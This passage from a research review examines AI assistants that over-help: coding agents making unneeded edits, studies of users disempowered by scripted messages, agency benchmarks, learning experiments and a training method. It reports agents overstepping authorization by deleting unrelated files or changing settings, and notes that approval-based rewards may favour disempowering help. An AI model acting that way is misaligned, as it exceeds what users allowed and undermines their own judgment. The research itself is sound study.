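The comparison with developers, however, depends on how needed code is defined. A second check also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The agents then did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better, though a standard based on the developer's patch favours the developer. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, code made up 58% of the extra edits. In the SWE-bench runs, 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed changed what the program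 did, for example by making it raise an error on a nearby input.

Agents sometimes go beyond the request, for instance by deleting unrelated files or changing settings the user never mentioned. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks in two versions, only one of which stated what the user had authorized. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios when that statement was left out and in none when it was included. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate of 19.5% over 10,000 runs, but the researchers built their scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

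### Scripts for personal decisions

Harm from an assistant's help is harder to see in a message to a partner than in a program, because the user can't run tests on the message. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto looked for this less visible harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

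They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts in ways that don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

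- **Reality distortion:** the assistant may lead the user to believe something false.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the assistant.

In a check, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

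Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Action distortion is the closest of the three to doing someone's task for them. Its most common form was complete scripting. Users asked what to say to someone they were attracted to, and Claude wrote the whole message, emojis included, and added instructions such as waiting three to four hours before sending it. Many users seem to have sent these messages unchanged and come straight back for the next one.

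In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Across the whole sample, 0.018% of conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study had no comparison group to show how often they do.

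### What users approve of

If assistants are rewarded for approval, it matters whether users like this kind of help. The researchers compared thumbs-up rates in conversations that users had chosen to rate. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had above-average rates. The rate was well below average in conversations that showed the user had already acted against their own values, but still above average in those that showed the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user hadn't realized it was false.

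A reward based on immediate approval would therefore favour writing the script and mostly miss the regret that follows. But the preference model that the researchers tested didn't clearly favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more answers to choose from, so on these prompts it neither created the problem nor corrected it.

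The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the people who rate conversations may have changed too. The researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

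### Testing whether assistants leave decisions to people

Conversations with real users differ in too many ways to compare assistants fairly. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, gave 25 models the same simulated requests instead. They tested six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency, with 500 requests for each. A language model, o3, scored every answer by deducting points for listed faults. Four of the behaviours bear on over-helping:

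| Behaviour | What the simulated user writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | A question that leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Encourage Learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer Important Decisions | A request to make a major life decision, with reasons why the assistant should | 39.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | An unusual value, and a choice between it and something like money | 42.1% |

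The learning test gives the clearest evidence of over-helping. The user asked not to be told the answer, but the typical assistant explained every step and then gave the answer.

In the test of important decisions, an assistant loses points for giving a recommendation the user asked for. Assistants typically hesitated and then gave one. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that nobody should base a decision such as quitting a job on one short exchange with an assistant, but a user who wanted a recommendation might disagree.

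The results also suggest a trade-off between leaving decisions to users and respecting their unusual values. Models from xAI scored lowest of all developers on the first, at 17.8%, but did well on the second, at 52.0%. Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern, with 59.5% and 25.1%. An assistant that readily pushes back may refuse to make users' decisions for them, but it may also tell them that their values are wrong.

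To check the scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the answers. Their ratings agreed moderately with o3's, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Individual raters agreed less with the average of the other raters, at 0.32, so people evidently differ about what supports a user's agency. The test covers only single exchanges, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Scores on clarifying questions already differed widely between generations. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%.

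### Learners who do worse alone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on what happens to people after they get the answer, which none of the above shows. The experiments had 1,222 participants, recruited online. One group solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without it. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

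| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

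How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who had access but didn't use it solved 89%. The AI's help can't explain their higher score, which suggests that those who chose not to use it were more skilled or motivated.

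The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so the results don't show lasting harm. Participants were also paid the same regardless of how well they did, which gave them little reason to practise.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to guide students partly reduced the harm.

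Other trials, reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), had mixed results. In one with 120 people, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, but these people had also chosen how to use the assistant, so the explanations may not have caused the gains.

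### Is it over-helping if the user asked?

These cases correspond to different parts of the theory:

| What the assistant does | Did the user ask for it? | Closest case in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Adds tests and documentation to a repair | Often not | Pre-solving, possibly welcome |
| Changes unrelated files | No | Help beyond what the user wants |
| Tells a student the answer when asked only to guide | No, the user asked it not to | Pre-solving against the user's wishes |
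| Steers someone with an unusual value towards money | No | Paternalism, if it overrides their choice |
| Writes a personal message or solves a fraction | Yes | Pre-solving on request |

The fourth case is closest to paternalism, but users can ignore advice, so it interferes with their choices much less than throwing away their cake would. The last case includes the scripts and most of the learning experiments, which provide much of the evidence of harm.

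One objection is that help someone asked for isn't over-helping. Writing a requested message is part of the assistant's task, like preheating the oven for a student who asks. *Who's in Charge?* partly supports this objection, since it doesn't treat deferring to an assistant or losing a skill as harmful in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to live by their values.

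A request shows only that the person wanted the help at the time. The help can still do more harm than good, and later regret is evidence of this by the person's own standards, not the designer's. So is the loss of a skill, if the person needed it. A student who copies answers and then fails an exam has lost something they presumably wanted, while someone halving a recipe may never need to work with fractions unaided. Both could make the same request, so the request alone doesn't show whether the person needs the skill.

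The reply based on lost skill has better evidence than the one based on regret, because the experiments on lost skill compared randomly chosen groups. The evidence of regret comes from a small number of conversations without a comparison group.

Neither reply shows that the assistant should refuse. Withholding an answer for the user's own good, without their consent, is itself paternalistic. Liu and colleagues want assistants to resemble good mentors, who know when not to help. But people who go to a mentor have usually agreed to be taught, and an assistant could ask for the same agreement by offering a choice between a hint and the answer.

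### Training an assistant to stop at a decision

Another approach is to train the assistant to do the routine parts of a task and stop when there is something to decide. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did this with a coding assistant that suggests how to continue a program. Their method, Empower, works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
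2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the next piece of the original text, for every possible length. Longer pieces are less probable.
3. Keep the longest piece whose probability, P, satisfies −log₂ P < η, where η is a threshold the designer chooses.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that piece and then stop.

The method needs no ratings from users and doesn't try to infer their goals. It relates to empowerment because a predictable action can carry only a little information about the future, so writing it for the person takes little control away from them. An unpredictable action may also carry little, since a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program.

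Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on attempts by a language model, Gemma 3, to solve 4,138 programming problems. They then had the same model play the human programmer on 554 new problems. With an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative, which shows that stopping early can help with the task itself.

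Eighteen people also tried both Empower and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. But Empower's suggestions were also about half as long and came less often, so people may simply have preferred fewer interruptions, regardless of the rule that decided where a suggestion ended.

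The threshold also differed between the two tests. In the simulation, η was 0.32, so a training example ended before its total probability fell below about 80%. In the study with people, η was 4, so the probability could fall to about 6%. A training example could then include three choices between two equally likely continuations before it had to end. The assistant that people preferred had therefore learned to make some of the choices that the method is meant to leave to them.

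Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems, where the aim is a working program and nobody needs to learn from writing it. The same rule could do harm in a lesson. The answer to 5/6 − 1/3 is almost perfectly predictable, so an assistant trained this way would probably fill it in for the student.
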